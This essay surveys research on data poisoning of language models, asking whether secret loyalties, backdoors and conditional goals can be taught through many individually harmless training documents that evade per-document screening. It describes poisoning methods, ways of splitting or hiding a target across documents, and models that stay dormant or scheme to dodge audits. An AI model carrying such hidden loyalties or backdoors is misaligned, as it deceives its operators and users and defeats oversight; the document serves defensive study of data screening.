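# Which Dispositions Can Be Taught to a Language Model Through Harmless-Looking Fragments

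## How training data can teach a model something no document says

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from an enormous collection of existing text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. A model's knowledge and habits come from this training, not from rules that programmers write for each situation. Anyone who can influence the training text therefore has some influence over the model's *dispositions*, its lasting tendencies to behave in certain ways.

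A model can learn a disposition from documents that spell it out, or from a pattern spread over many documents, none of which mentions the disposition. Such patterns are hard to detect for people who check training data for tampering, because they generally check documents one at a time. Which dispositions could a model learn from documents that each look harmless, and which would need at least one document that reveals the aim?

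### Learning from examples

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field for policymakers, describes how developers build a model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model processes billions or trillions of examples. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Whenever a prediction is off, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. This produces a base model, which has learned a great deal and continues any text it is given. In *fine-tuning*, developers train the model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers helpfully. They also use reinforcement learning at this later stage, scoring the model's outputs and strengthening whatever scores well.

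All this is useful because the model generalizes, meaning it can handle cases it did not see in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model trained on enough 19th-century English romantic poetry, which can recognise new poems in that style and write more of them. No poem in the collection lists the rules of the style. The model can still learn the style because training strengthens whatever lowers the error, and a representation of the style lowers the error on all the poems at once, while memorising a poem helps only with that poem.

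A model can also learn a fact that no document states. For example, a model might be trained on a few hundred diary entries from an invented town called Ostrey. One diarist returns a library book on a Monday. Another finds the library locked on a Tuesday. A third plans a week of errands and leaves the library for Wednesday. No entry gives the opening hours, but a model that somehow represents "the library closes on Tuesdays" will predict the diaries a little better than one that doesn't. The closing day is a *latent* fact, which means it is unstated but explains many documents at once. If the model later answers a direct question about the library with no diary in its prompt, researchers call this out-of-context reasoning.

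Many pieces of weak evidence can add up to strong evidence. Suppose each diary entry is only 5 percent more probable if the library closes on Tuesdays than if it stays open. One entry is almost worthless as evidence, but if the entries are independent, the factors multiply, and 200 of them favour the Tuesday closing by $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000 to one. This figure is only an illustration, because real documents are not independent and a neural network does not calculate odds this neatly. Still, the *learner*, the model in training, can draw on the combined evidence of all the entries, while a person who reads a single entry gets only the factor of 1.05.

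### Poisoning and screening

*Data poisoning* is tampering with training data to change the resulting model. Pretraining is more exposed than fine-tuning because so much of its text comes from the public web, where anyone can write. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would be roughly 0.27 percent of Dolma, a common pretraining collection. Fine-tuning data is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs an insider to alter it.

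An outsider who plants text in training data has little control over the result. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, calls the method "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot tell whether the text will survive filtering or have the intended effect. However, the report describes a case from outside the laboratory in which a security researcher who goes by "Pliny the Liberator" placed text in public code repositories in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on that text, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails.

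Much of the research on poisoning concerns *backdoors*. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears, often a particular phrase, and then does what the attacker chose. Ordinary tests are a poor way to find a backdoor because the tester would have to guess the trigger.

The obvious defence is to remove harmful documents before training. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). A classifier scored every document for harmfulness, and they removed those above a threshold. They then trained models from scratch with and without the filter. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, where guessing would give 25 percent, accuracy was 33.7 percent without the filter and 30.8 percent with it. The filter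 caused no significant drop in the model's other abilities. Their most accurate classifier used a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and cost too much to run on the whole collection, so they used a much smaller one.

*Deep Ignorance*, from EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, describes a filter that needs even less computing. It first checked more than 400 million documents against a list of about 6,000 terms. About 90 percent passed. The rest, which contained two or more of the terms, went to a small classifier. The whole process added less than 1 percent to the total computing. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that most work on data selection judges whole documents. That study judges single tokens instead, which makes the filter more precise but doesn't broaden what it can catch, because it still looks for undesired content at a particular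 place in the text.

One reason nobody reads the collection as a whole is that it would take too many comparisons. Judging 400 million documents one at a time takes 400 million judgements. Comparing every pair would take about 80 million billion, and a pattern may not show until many more than two documents are compared. The other reason is that screening was developed for problems that a single document can contain. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous by themselves, so removing the page they are on helps. But the Ostrey diaries have no single page whose removal would keep the library's closing day from the model. A reviewer trying to do that could read every entry carefully and still have no reason to object to most of them.

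### What someone might want to teach

Opening hours are a fact, but an attacker is more likely to care about behaviour. The *target* is the disposition that someone wants the trained model to have. It might be a persona, an allegiance or a conditional goal, and harmless invented examples are enough to show how these differ.

A *persona* is a character, with a set of traits, that a model can speak and act as. One example is a retired lighthouse keeper who distrusts telephones and ends every piece of advice with a remark about the tide. Many models could describe him after reading about him, but a model that has adopted him as its persona answers a question about tax forms in his voice and ends with a remark about the tide.

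An *allegiance* is a disposition to favour the interests of a particular person or group, called the *principal*. For example, a model might favour an invented tea merchant, Marrow & Finch, whenever a user asks for a recommendation and several brands would do equally well. A *conditional goal* is one the model pursues only when some condition holds. For example, the model might try to steer the conversation to chess if the user has mentioned rain, and otherwise behave like any other assistant. The categories overlap, since an allegiance to the tea merchant would also be conditional if the model acted on it only in December.

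A model that favors a tea merchant is a minor concern, but one that secretly favors a government or a company executive is more serious. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to the operators, auditors or users. The paper mentions one deployed frontier model that systematically consulted a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

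Security researchers worry about this partly because a single model now works for so many people. Banerjee and Aarne open with a scenario set in 2028, in which a handful of coding agents write most new American software. A hostile intelligence service that subverts one agent no longer has to break into companies one by one. Their report distinguishes *sabotage*, which makes a model worse at its job, from *subversion*, which makes it work for the attacker, and describes a range of subversion.

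They put systematic ideological bias, such as a slant towards the Chinese Communist Party, at the mild end. They think it could do real harm, but it appears consistently, so evaluators can find it by asking about politics repeatedly. Removing it is harder because its source is difficult to trace among trillions of tokens. Basic backdoors come next. In one of their examples, a model works out from context that it is writing code for the US government and then inserts subtle vulnerabilities. Backdoors are already feasible, and they can stay inactive during an evaluation.

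A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty, the most extreme case, would need no trigger. It would scheme for its principal across all kinds of situations and adapt its behaviour to avoid detection. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and agency for this but might soon acquire them. They considered it unclear whether poisoned pretraining data could install such a loyalty. They also said that the same poisoning technique might produce a basic backdoor in a less capable model and a sophisticated loyalty in a more capable one. If so, a reviewer cannot judge how dangerous a dataset is without some idea of which model will be trained on it.

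The range is sensible, but it has a gap in the middle. The model that favours Marrow & Finch has no trigger phrase and does no scheming, and an evaluator who asked it only about politics would not notice its allegiance. A narrow, dull allegiance may be harder to find than a broad political slant, even if it is no more sophisticated. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes test models with roughly this kind of loyalty, which auditors had trouble finding when they could only question the models. Monitoring the training data did reveal the poisoned examples. That is encouraging for anyone who screens data, but it only helps when some of the examples look poisoned.

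### The 250 documents

Researchers used to measure the text an attacker would have to plant as a percentage of the training data, which for a modern training collection means a vast amount of text. Souly and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested that assumption by pretraining models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (a parameter is one adjustable number in the model). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data and trained every configuration three times, for 72 models in all. The documents were meant to create a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared.

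The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The team measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as noticeable damage, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

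The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other experiments. One taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. In the other, which involved fine-tuning, the attack worked about as well after the team raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The widely repeated figure of 250 documents comes from a study of one very simple behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors added by fine-tuning to a model that uses software tools, also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share of the data. But in its 161 runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 percent of the data. Anthropic's own account of the 250-document study leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour.

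Not everything a model picks up in pretraining lasts. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text in public discussions to favour one of two entities. At the highest dose, 0.1 percent of tokens, their smallest model chose the favoured entity 74 percent of the time, up from 55 percent. Fine-tuning removed more than half of that shift, and over 85 percent of the shift in the larger models.

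Even with those reservations, the result weakens the case for filtering. Banerjee and Aarne consider a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens. A filter that catches 99.9 percent of the poison forces the attacker to plant a thousand times as much, which is still only about 0.0003 percent of the training data. This calculation assumes that the filter can recognise poisoned documents.

In the 250-document study, a reviewer could have spotted the attack in any one of the poisoned documents. Each began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then a run of random tokens. A hurried reviewer might have let it through as web junk, but every document contained both the trigger and the gibberish it was meant to produce. Because the models saw the complete lesson 250 times rather than assembling it from 250 pieces, the study shows how little poison an attacker needs but not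 that a target can be split across documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) doesn't show this either, since each of its poisoned documents linked the trigger to the action. Its backdoor survived clean later training, but the paper leaves open whether behaviour that goes beyond a fixed string would last as well.

Any reviewer would approve a few hundred stories whose characters drink Marrow & Finch tea, and rightly so. A model trained on them might learn to favour the merchant, but the stories are equally consistent with it learning only that the tea is popular, or that storytellers like the name. What it learns depends on both the stories and everything it already knew. When do harmless fragments together teach a model a harmful disposition?

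## What it means for a fragment to be innocuous

Most people would call a story about Marrow & Finch tea harmless, but they could mean different things. They might mean that tea hurts nobody, that the story doesn't reveal a plan to make a model favour the merchant, or that the web is full of such stories. A filter that checks for one of these can easily miss the others.

### Three senses of the word

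A document is *harmless* if a person could read it and act on it without hurting anyone. It is *uninformative* if reading it barely changes the reviewer's idea of what someone might be trying to teach the model. It is *ordinary* if documents like it are common in the training data.

A document can have any one of these properties without the other two. Suppose the target is a model that recommends Marrow & Finch whenever tea comes up. A memo telling an assistant to do this is harmless, because at worst someone drinks the recommended tea, but it states the target outright and few web pages look like it. A bicycle-theft guide written in rhyming couplets is uninformative, because it has nothing to do with tea, but it is harmful and strange. Now suppose the target is a model that sneers at people's spelling. A forum post in which someone sneers at a stranger's spelling is ordinary, because the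 web has millions of them, but it is mildly harmful and shows exactly the target behaviour.

Anthropic's filter for weapons information tested for harm. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues planted might pass a similar test because random tokens are harmless, even though the documents were both informative and unusual.

Other filters check for the target itself. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) studies how a model can pick up a preference for an animal from text that doesn't mention the animal. The researchers rejected any document that named an animal on a list, so even a harmless page about a dog show would fail. The filter rejected 3,126 of the 24,126 documents it checked, or about 13 percent. The researchers also screened the text that the model wrote during training. Apparently they didn't assume that screening for listed words would catch every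 reference, because they later asked a larger model whether the passages that got through still referred to the target animal.

### Who is reading

An *innocuous fragment* is a training document that a specified reviewer, reading it alone, would have no reason to remove. The definition has to name a reviewer because reviewers disagree. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a tool that reads a dataset and predicts what *misalignment* a model would learn from it, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended, such as deceiving users. The researchers tested the tool on UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that already passes the filter OpenAI applies to fine-tuning data. The tool still flagged some rows as likely to cause trouble, so those rows were innocuous to the filter but not to the tool. On a multiple-choice test of four models, removing the flagged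 rows led to less added misalignment than the other ways of cleaning the data for three models, and tied for the fourth.

A description of a reviewer should state what it knows, what it is looking for and how many good documents it is willing to lose. That tolerance affects how many fragments count as innocuous, from all of them if the reviewer removes nothing to none if it removes everything. For example, a reviewer who knew about the plan for Marrow & Finch could delete every document that names the merchant, but this would also delete any honest reviews of its tea.

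A reviewer in this sense reads one document at a time. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) instead gives an auditor a whole dataset and asks what a model trained on it would do differently. The researchers instruct the auditor to look for a consistent pattern across many examples, and warn that a dataset can seem ordinary and still induce one of the listed behaviours. They had verified that training on each dataset made the corresponding behaviour more frequent. They also warn that some datasets contain very little sign of what they induce, so an auditor who reads the whole dataset may still miss the behaviour.

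### Decomposition

A *decomposition* is a set of innocuous fragments that together, but not singly, give the learner the target. To make this testable, let $C$ be the ordinary training data, let $F$ be the set of fragments, and let $b(X)$ be how often the learner shows the target after training on $X$. Then $F$ is a decomposition, for a particular reviewer and learner, if:

1. the reviewer, reading each fragment alone, keeps all of them;
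2. $b(C \cup F)$ is well above $b(C)$;
3. $b(C \cup S)$ stays close to $b(C)$ for any subset $S$ of at most $k$ fragments, and so does $b(C \cup F')$, where $F'$ is a matched control: a set of documents of the same number, length and subject that lacks the pattern.

The number $k$ is needed because evidence usually builds up gradually. In the Ostrey diaries example, 20 entries favour the Tuesday closing by less than three to one, 100 favour it by about 130 to one, and no single entry completes the lesson. Anyone who reports a decomposition therefore has to say how small the failing subsets were. They cannot test every subset, because there are more than $10^{27}$ ways to choose 20 diaries from 200, so in practice they would train on a few subsets chosen at random.

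Suppose a model trained on the diaries answers "Tuesday" when someone asks about the library. It might have inferred the closing day from them, or it might guess Tuesday for any small-town library. The matched control, a second copy trained on 200 diaries from a town whose library never closes, would help to distinguish these explanations.

The 250-document experiment shows that whether a set of documents counts as a decomposition can depend on the reviewer. The attack failed with 100 documents, so the set of 250 passes the subset test for $k = 100$. If the reviewer is a filter that only checks for dangerous content, the documents may pass that too, and the definition would then count them as a decomposition even though each one contains the entire lesson. A reviewer looking for the specific target would reject them all. A claim of decomposition is therefore more interesting when the reviewer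 is better.

Two other ways of getting a target past a reviewer resemble decomposition. *Dilution* mixes a few revealing documents into many clean ones. If 250 of 400 million documents are revealing, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has about a 0.6 percent chance of seeing any of them. A reviewer who reads everything will see all 250, and removing them solves the problem. *Concealment* hides a message inside a single document, such as a diary in which the first letters of the lines spell the merchant's name. A careful reader can find the message without opening another document. In a decomposition, reading more documents or reading each one more closely is not enough, because the reviewer has to combine information from different documents.

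*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) is harder to classify. Every training example showed behaviour that was right for its own setting, but the models carried it into settings where it was wrong. On questions about gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4 percent before fine-tuning, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1 percent afterwards. On privacy, it rose from at most 2.4 percent to at least 11.9 percent. A reviewer who judged each example in its own setting would have kept them all. The training set would count as a decomposition if a small number of its examples had no such effect. If a few were enough to produce the effect, it would be better to say that each example teaches a habit that is harmful only in other settings.

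### Secrets made of unclassified parts

Governments have long argued over whether harmless pieces can add up to a dangerous whole. Section 1.7(e) of the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which set US rules for classified information, lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an "additional association or relationship" that the individual items do not. That relationship must also meet the order's normal standards for secrecy, including that an official can reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security and can identify or describe the damage. An earlier order contained the same rule, and the Federation of American Scientists reported that the head of the Navy had told classifiers to pay more attention to the rule.

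This is close to the definition of a decomposition, but it has no equivalent of the number $k$. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter first published as an article in 1992, discusses a hypothetical guide under which the location of one missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are secret. That leaves it unclear whether a list of 23 silos is secret, or a list of 499. Similarly, real guides classified inventories of communications equipment once they were "substantially complete", and classifiers had to decide whether that meant 75 percent or 99.

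The chapter opposes classifying such compilations unless the compiler has added something of substance. An adversary can collect unclassified items too, so classifying the finished collection achieves little. The chapter relies on what some classifiers call the keystone principle, a Department of Energy rule that officials must not divide classified information into parts that are all unclassified. For example, if someone cuts a secret photograph into a jigsaw puzzle, at least one key piece has to stay secret. When a collection of unclassified items reveals a secret, someone probably made a mistake earlier, and the remedy is to classify one or more of the items.

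The keystone principle is a rule for officials, who make it true by choosing a piece of information and locking it away. Nobody does this for training data, so a reviewer can't assume that every target requires at least one revealing document and that finding it would defeat the attack. Cryptographers can use secret sharing to split a secret into shares that reveal nothing until enough of them are combined, so there is no general law that some piece must give the secret away.

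A weaker supporting argument in the chapter is that an unclassified item does zero damage by definition, and any number of zeros add up to zero. This works only if each item's damage is exactly zero, not just negligible, and if the total damage is the sum of the damage from each item. The evidence in the Ostrey diaries, for example, does not add up to zero.

A 1959 Atomic Energy Commission bulletin, quoted in the chapter, gives a more practical answer. A single production record might reveal too little to classify, but many records together would reveal an important total. The bulletin told officials to classify so many of the records that the rest could not reveal the total. Someone cleaning training data could similarly delete diaries until too few remained to teach the closing day. But they would lose many good diaries, and they would need to know beforehand to worry about the library.

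Another sensible rule in the chapter is that officials should assume that anyone who receives a piece of information is highly qualified in the field and already knows all the related material the government has released. In training, the learner may best fit that description, because it processes each new document using everything it has already learned. A small filter is much less qualified, and it may keep a fragment because it lacks the knowledge that makes the fragment significant.

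### The mosaic objection

American courts use the term *mosaic theory* for the idea that harmless pieces can form a dangerous whole. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), an appeals court compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic from "bits and pieces of seemingly innocuous information". Privacy researchers see the same effect with quasi-identifiers, such as postcode and date of birth. Each is common to many people, but the two together can identify one person.

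Almost any piece could belong to some mosaic. In the abstract of a 2005 *Yale Law Journal* note, reproduced on the website Free Government Information, David Pozen calls the mosaic theory "essentially valid" but says that agencies have applied it in ways that are unfalsifiable and open to abuse. He told WNYC Studios that year that the argument could extend to "pretty much anything". An agency only has to suggest that some unknown adversary might combine a document with something else, and nobody can prove that this won't happen. Jaffer (2010) writes in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but that people usually offer it as an argument.

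Pozen's worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, in which the government used the theory to close a whole category of deportation hearings without considering what any particular hearing might reveal. He preferred the approach in *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*. A reporter wanted summary statistics on a type of search warrant, and the government said adversaries could use them to adjust their methods. The court examined that claim independently, found it too weak, and ordered the government to release the statistics.

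The objection applies to training data as well. A weather report from Ostrey or this morning's football results could be a fragment of something. But a set of documents is a decomposition only as a whole and in relation to a named target, and researchers can test for this by training one copy of a model with the set and another with a matched control, then checking whether the target appears. A claim that some tea stories form a decomposition is much easier to refute than a claim that some deportation hearings form a mosaic, because no court can rerun history to see what an adversary would have done without a document.

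That answer is less helpful to a company that has to screen data without a specific target. It can't remove every document that might belong to some decomposition, because any document might. Secrecy officials with a vague standard have tended to remove too much. Lauren Harper of the Knight First Amendment Institute writes in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification* (2026) that American agencies reported 49 million decisions to carry existing secrecy markings into new documents in 2017, the last year with usable figures. She also says the CIA often overrules the State Department's decisions to release documents, so even trained reviewers disagree about whether the same text is sensitive.

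One alternative is to track what the pieces add up to. In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a reporter asked for readiness ratings for all 168 of the Army's major combat units. Under an Army regulation, the ratings for a single unit were unclassified. The trial court pointed out that different people could request one unit each. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt very early, and the appeals court sided with the Army. The Army's reply assumes a reviewer who remembers earlier requests, but a filter that scores training documents separately doesn't take earlier documents into account.

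### One false fact, two datasets

Researchers had already found that fine-tuning a model on harmful answers in one narrow field, such as bad medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether false but harmless answers can do the same. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, on wrong answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted by how wrong they were. A mildly wrong answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a very wrong one might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The model gave misaligned answers to 4 percent of unrelated test questions after training on the mildest arithmetic errors, and to more than 60 percent after training on the worst.

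The team then tried changing one fact at a time. They chose 12 facts that the model clearly believed, such as the result of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, and built three datasets for each. To build each dataset, they had a model answer everyday questions under a hidden instruction, then deleted the instruction so that only the questions and answers went into training. For the referendum, the questions included requests for a pub quiz and for help planning a weekend in Paris.

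The hidden instruction for the control dataset gave the true result. The instruction for the *instructed-false* dataset told the model to answer based on a stated falsehood, such as that Remain had won, and never to admit it was false. The instruction for the *immersive-false* dataset described a world in which Remain had won and told the model that it knew this to be true. Both false datasets taught the trained model to assert the same falsehood.

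The instructed-false datasets caused more misalignment for all 12 facts on one set of test questions. On another set, they caused more for 11 facts and tied on the remaining one. The gap was wide for some facts, such as one about Pluto, and almost zero for others. Models trained on the true versions misbehaved no more than usual, so neither the topic nor the style of the questions caused the misalignment.

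The researchers attribute the misalignment to models having to assert what they don't believe. They measured belief with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and scores how true the model takes a statement to be. The more strongly a trained model still favoured the true fact internally, the more misaligned it was. The correlation was 0.96 for the instructed-false models and 0.80 for the immersive-false ones, leaving out Pluto, which didn't fit. These correlations are strong but come from a small number of facts. Belief also can't be the only factor, because the immersive-false models still tended to be less misaligned than instructed-false models with the same remaining belief in the truth.

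The team also checked whether anyone could have detected the difference beforehand. They ran the datasets for seven of the facts through the safety classifier Llama Guard and through GPT-4o, which they asked to judge harm. For comparison, they ran good and bad advice through the same two filters.

| Dataset | Flagged by Llama Guard | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Most-flagged false-fact dataset | 2.25% | 1.25% |
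| Bad medical advice | 75.8% | 95.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Good medical advice | 18.3% | 0% |
| Prudent financial advice | 48.8% | 0% |

Both filters flagged openly harmful advice, although Llama Guard seems to have reacted partly to its subject matter. Neither flagged many of the false facts, however the team had produced them.

A classifier that only counted words told the two kinds of text apart with 89.3 percent accuracy. But when Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested it on a fact absent from its training data, accuracy fell to 59.6 percent, where guessing would give 50. It had mostly learned the wording that went with each fact. The team also tried *persona vectors*, directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. These detected the falsehood in both datasets but did not reliably show which would do more damage. Only the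 sycophancy vector separated the two versions on every fact, and the researchers suspect that this reflected the obedient tone of the instructed answers.

The datasets were harmless, but not every reviewer would have found them innocuous. A fact-checker could have rejected any answer that said Remain won the referendum, and would have been right to remove both versions. Fact-checking may still not be enough. As the team points out, true news that contradicts what a model learned earlier is indistinguishable to the model from a falsehood. Training on such news might have the same effect, though this is untested, and a fact-checker would approve every document.

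The experiment does not demonstrate a decomposition, because the false claim runs through each dataset and the team varied how it produced the answers, not how many it produced. The experiment also used one fine-tuning method and two model families, and the resulting misalignment was broad enough for standard tests to detect. The researchers expect misalignment that appears only under certain conditions to be much harder to catch. They cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which diluting the harmful data hid the misalignment from general tests, though it still appeared on prompts that resembled the training data.

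If the explanation about belief is right, a reviewer can't tell whether a document is safe from its text alone. An answer saying that Remain won the Brexit referendum contradicts what a recent model learned in training, but it might not harm a model trained only on text from before the vote, which doesn't include the result.

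## What models have inferred from scattered documents

The Brexit datasets repeated one false claim throughout, so models trained on them had nothing to piece together. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) had already studied the harder case, in which each document contains only a little of the evidence. The concern was that if developers delete every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data, a model might still infer the fact from hints in the remaining documents. The team tested this with harmless facts, mainly on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models are now several generations old, so the results show what was possible in 2024.

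### Inductive out-of-context reasoning

The researchers call the ability *inductive out-of-context reasoning*. Let $z$ be a latent fact, such as the day the Ostrey library closes. A function $\varphi_T$ generates training documents $d_1, \dots, d_n \sim \varphi_T(z)$, and another function $\varphi_E$ generates test questions $Q \sim \varphi_E(z)$. The model trains on the documents, then answers the questions with no documents in its prompt and without writing out its reasoning. The questions must look different from the documents, and a model should be able to answer them well only if it has learned $z$. For Ostrey, $\varphi_T$ would produce diary entries and $\varphi_E$ might produce requests to plan a day of errands, which a model could not answer well just by imitating diaries.

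*Inductive* means that the conclusion rests on many observations. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026) uses *out-of-context reasoning* more broadly, for any conclusion that takes real reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the text the model is processing. An example would be a model that immediately names the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature for the year Taylor Swift was born. It presumably finds the year and then the winner while computing its answer. With inductive reasoning, some of the reasoning may happen earlier, during training, as the model finds a compact way to represent many documents.

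A model might also answer "Paris" for any unknown city because Paris is famous. So for most questions, the team's baseline was how often a model gave the same answer when asked about something else.

### Cities and coins

In the *Locations* task, code names such as "City 50337" stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. One document might give the distance from City 50337 to Santiago as 11,800 kilometres, and another might place City 50337 north of Kinshasa. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden city, and the researchers added random errors of up to 200 kilometres to the distances. Each hidden city had 5,045 examples, about a thousand facts phrased five ways each, for a total of 25,225.

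When asked which city a code name stood for, GPT-3.5 answered correctly 56 percent of the time, averaged over ten training runs. It could also use what it had learned to pick a common local food from five options, giving 57 percent probability to the right one even though the wrong ones came from neighbouring countries.

A person would need far fewer documents. Allowing for error and rounding, the places 11,800 kilometres from Santiago form a ring covering about 4 percent of the Earth's surface, and three or four such rings would usually overlap in only one small region. The team didn't look for the smallest number of examples that would work, so the experiment doesn't show whether a small subset would have failed, which the definition of a decomposition requires. They also didn't try to hide anything. Every example began with a note saying that a company encodes real cities with ID numbers,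 so a reviewer would have known the documents were about disguised cities.

The model's existing knowledge also affected the result. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to identify it as Istanbul, even when the documents included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could distinguish Paris from London but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city, so the researchers chose famous cities.

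The *Coins* task is more like the Ostrey diaries, because each document is very weak evidence. Each document was a few lines of code whose output depended on one flip of a named coin. In half of the training runs, the biased coins landed on their favoured side 70 percent of the time, and in the other half 80 percent. If the favoured side is heads, one head is only 8/7 times as likely from the 80 percent coin as from the 70 percent coin, and one tail is 3/2 times as likely from the 70 percent coin.

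The researchers calculated how many flips an ideal observer would need to tell these coins apart. The observer counts the heads, $H$, in $n$ flips and chooses the stronger bias if $H$ reaches a cut-off $\tau$. If both biases are equally likely at the start, the observer is wrong less than 10 percent of the time when

$$\tfrac{1}{2}P(H \ge \tau \mid 0.7) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(H < \tau \mid 0.8) < 0.1.$$

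The smallest $n$ that makes this possible is 122, and an error rate below 5 percent requires an $n$ of 200. A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer as the first figure. The expected numbers of heads differ by $0.1n$, and their standard deviations are about $0.46\sqrt{n}$ and $0.40\sqrt{n}$. The cut-off has to be about 1.28 standard deviations from each expected number, so $0.1n \approx 1.28 \times 0.86\sqrt{n}$, which gives an $n$ of about 121.

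Each model trained on 1,500 examples per coin. When asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every model leaned towards 0.8, whichever was correct. But models that had trained on the 0.8 coin leaned further, and this difference let the researchers correctly sort 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The models had therefore learned something about the coin's bias, even though many of them gave the wrong answer.

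Models trained on a coin that landed heads 80 percent of the time also exaggerated the bias, giving heads a probability of more than 90 percent. The researchers did not know why, but suggested that the cause might be earlier chatbot training or something undisclosed in OpenAI's fine-tuning service. If the same happens with dispositions, a slight tendency in the documents could produce a stronger one in the model.

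### Functions and parities

In *Functions*, random six-letter names stood for 19 simple operations, such as adding 14 or dividing by 3 and rounding down. Most documents about a function showed its output for one number. GPT-3.5 trained on 96,000 examples, and about half of them combined functions or added a number to a function's result. Only eight functions appeared in those combinations, so the team could test whether the model would learn to combine the others.

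GPT-3.5 could write a correct Python definition for most of the simple functions, though it had more trouble with those that both multiplied and added. It could also work backwards from an output to an input. Its failures were hard to predict. It defined $x - 1$ correctly about 65 percent of the time but showed no sign that it could define $x + 5$, for which it often gave $x + 1$, $x + 2$ or $x + 3$. Combining functions was harder. The model beat the baseline by 20 percent when it had to add or subtract two functions' outputs, but by only 6 percent when it had to apply one function to the output of another.

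The experiments included constants as large as 1,000 to test whether the model had just seen these functions many times before. GPT-3.5 could define functions such as $x + 883$, which suggests that a latent can be fairly arbitrary, although that function was among those given extra training in combinations.

*Parity Learning* used eight hidden variables, four equal to 1 and four equal to 0. Each of the 32,000 examples gave only whether the sum of four to six of the variables was odd or even. One such answer usually reveals nothing about any single variable, which makes the task nearly a form of secret sharing. When asked directly for the values, GPT-3.5 still gave the correct ones an average probability of about 80 percent. Llama 3, an open-weight model, also beat the baseline with 384,000 examples, and its 8-billion-parameter version was better at stating the values than its 70-billion-parameter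 version.

All of these tasks gave the hidden fact a name, such as "City 50337", to which the model could attach what it learned. Most dispositions come without a name. For example, a set of stories meant to make a model favour Marrow & Finch would not include a name for that preference. The *Mixture of Functions* task tested whether a model could learn a hidden fact that had no name. The researchers picked two of five functions for each training run. Each of the 6,000 documents showed three inputs and their outputs for one of the two functions, without naming it. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. When asked to pick the two functions from a list of five, it did poorly, although better than the baseline.

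GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. They still warned that the ability was unreliable and sensitive to the wording of prompts, and thought that models of the time were unlikely to show it where it would matter for safety. In a forum post about the work, they add that basically every task they tried worked, but that they had picked tasks they expected to work and adjusted the difficulty.

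### Reading the documents together

The team also tried putting up to 200 of the documents in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training on them, a method called *in-context learning*. This worked less well on every task. On Locations, Coins and Parity Learning it essentially failed, and going from 10 documents to 200 made little or no difference.

This matters for screening because a reviewer could be a language model that reads many documents at once. GPT-3.5 would have been a poor reviewer, since it could learn the hidden city from training but could not identify it when shown 200 relevant documents. But the researchers did not let it write out its reasoning, and they did not try to get the best results from in-context learning. A reviewer that could draw the rings on a map would have found the city much more easily.

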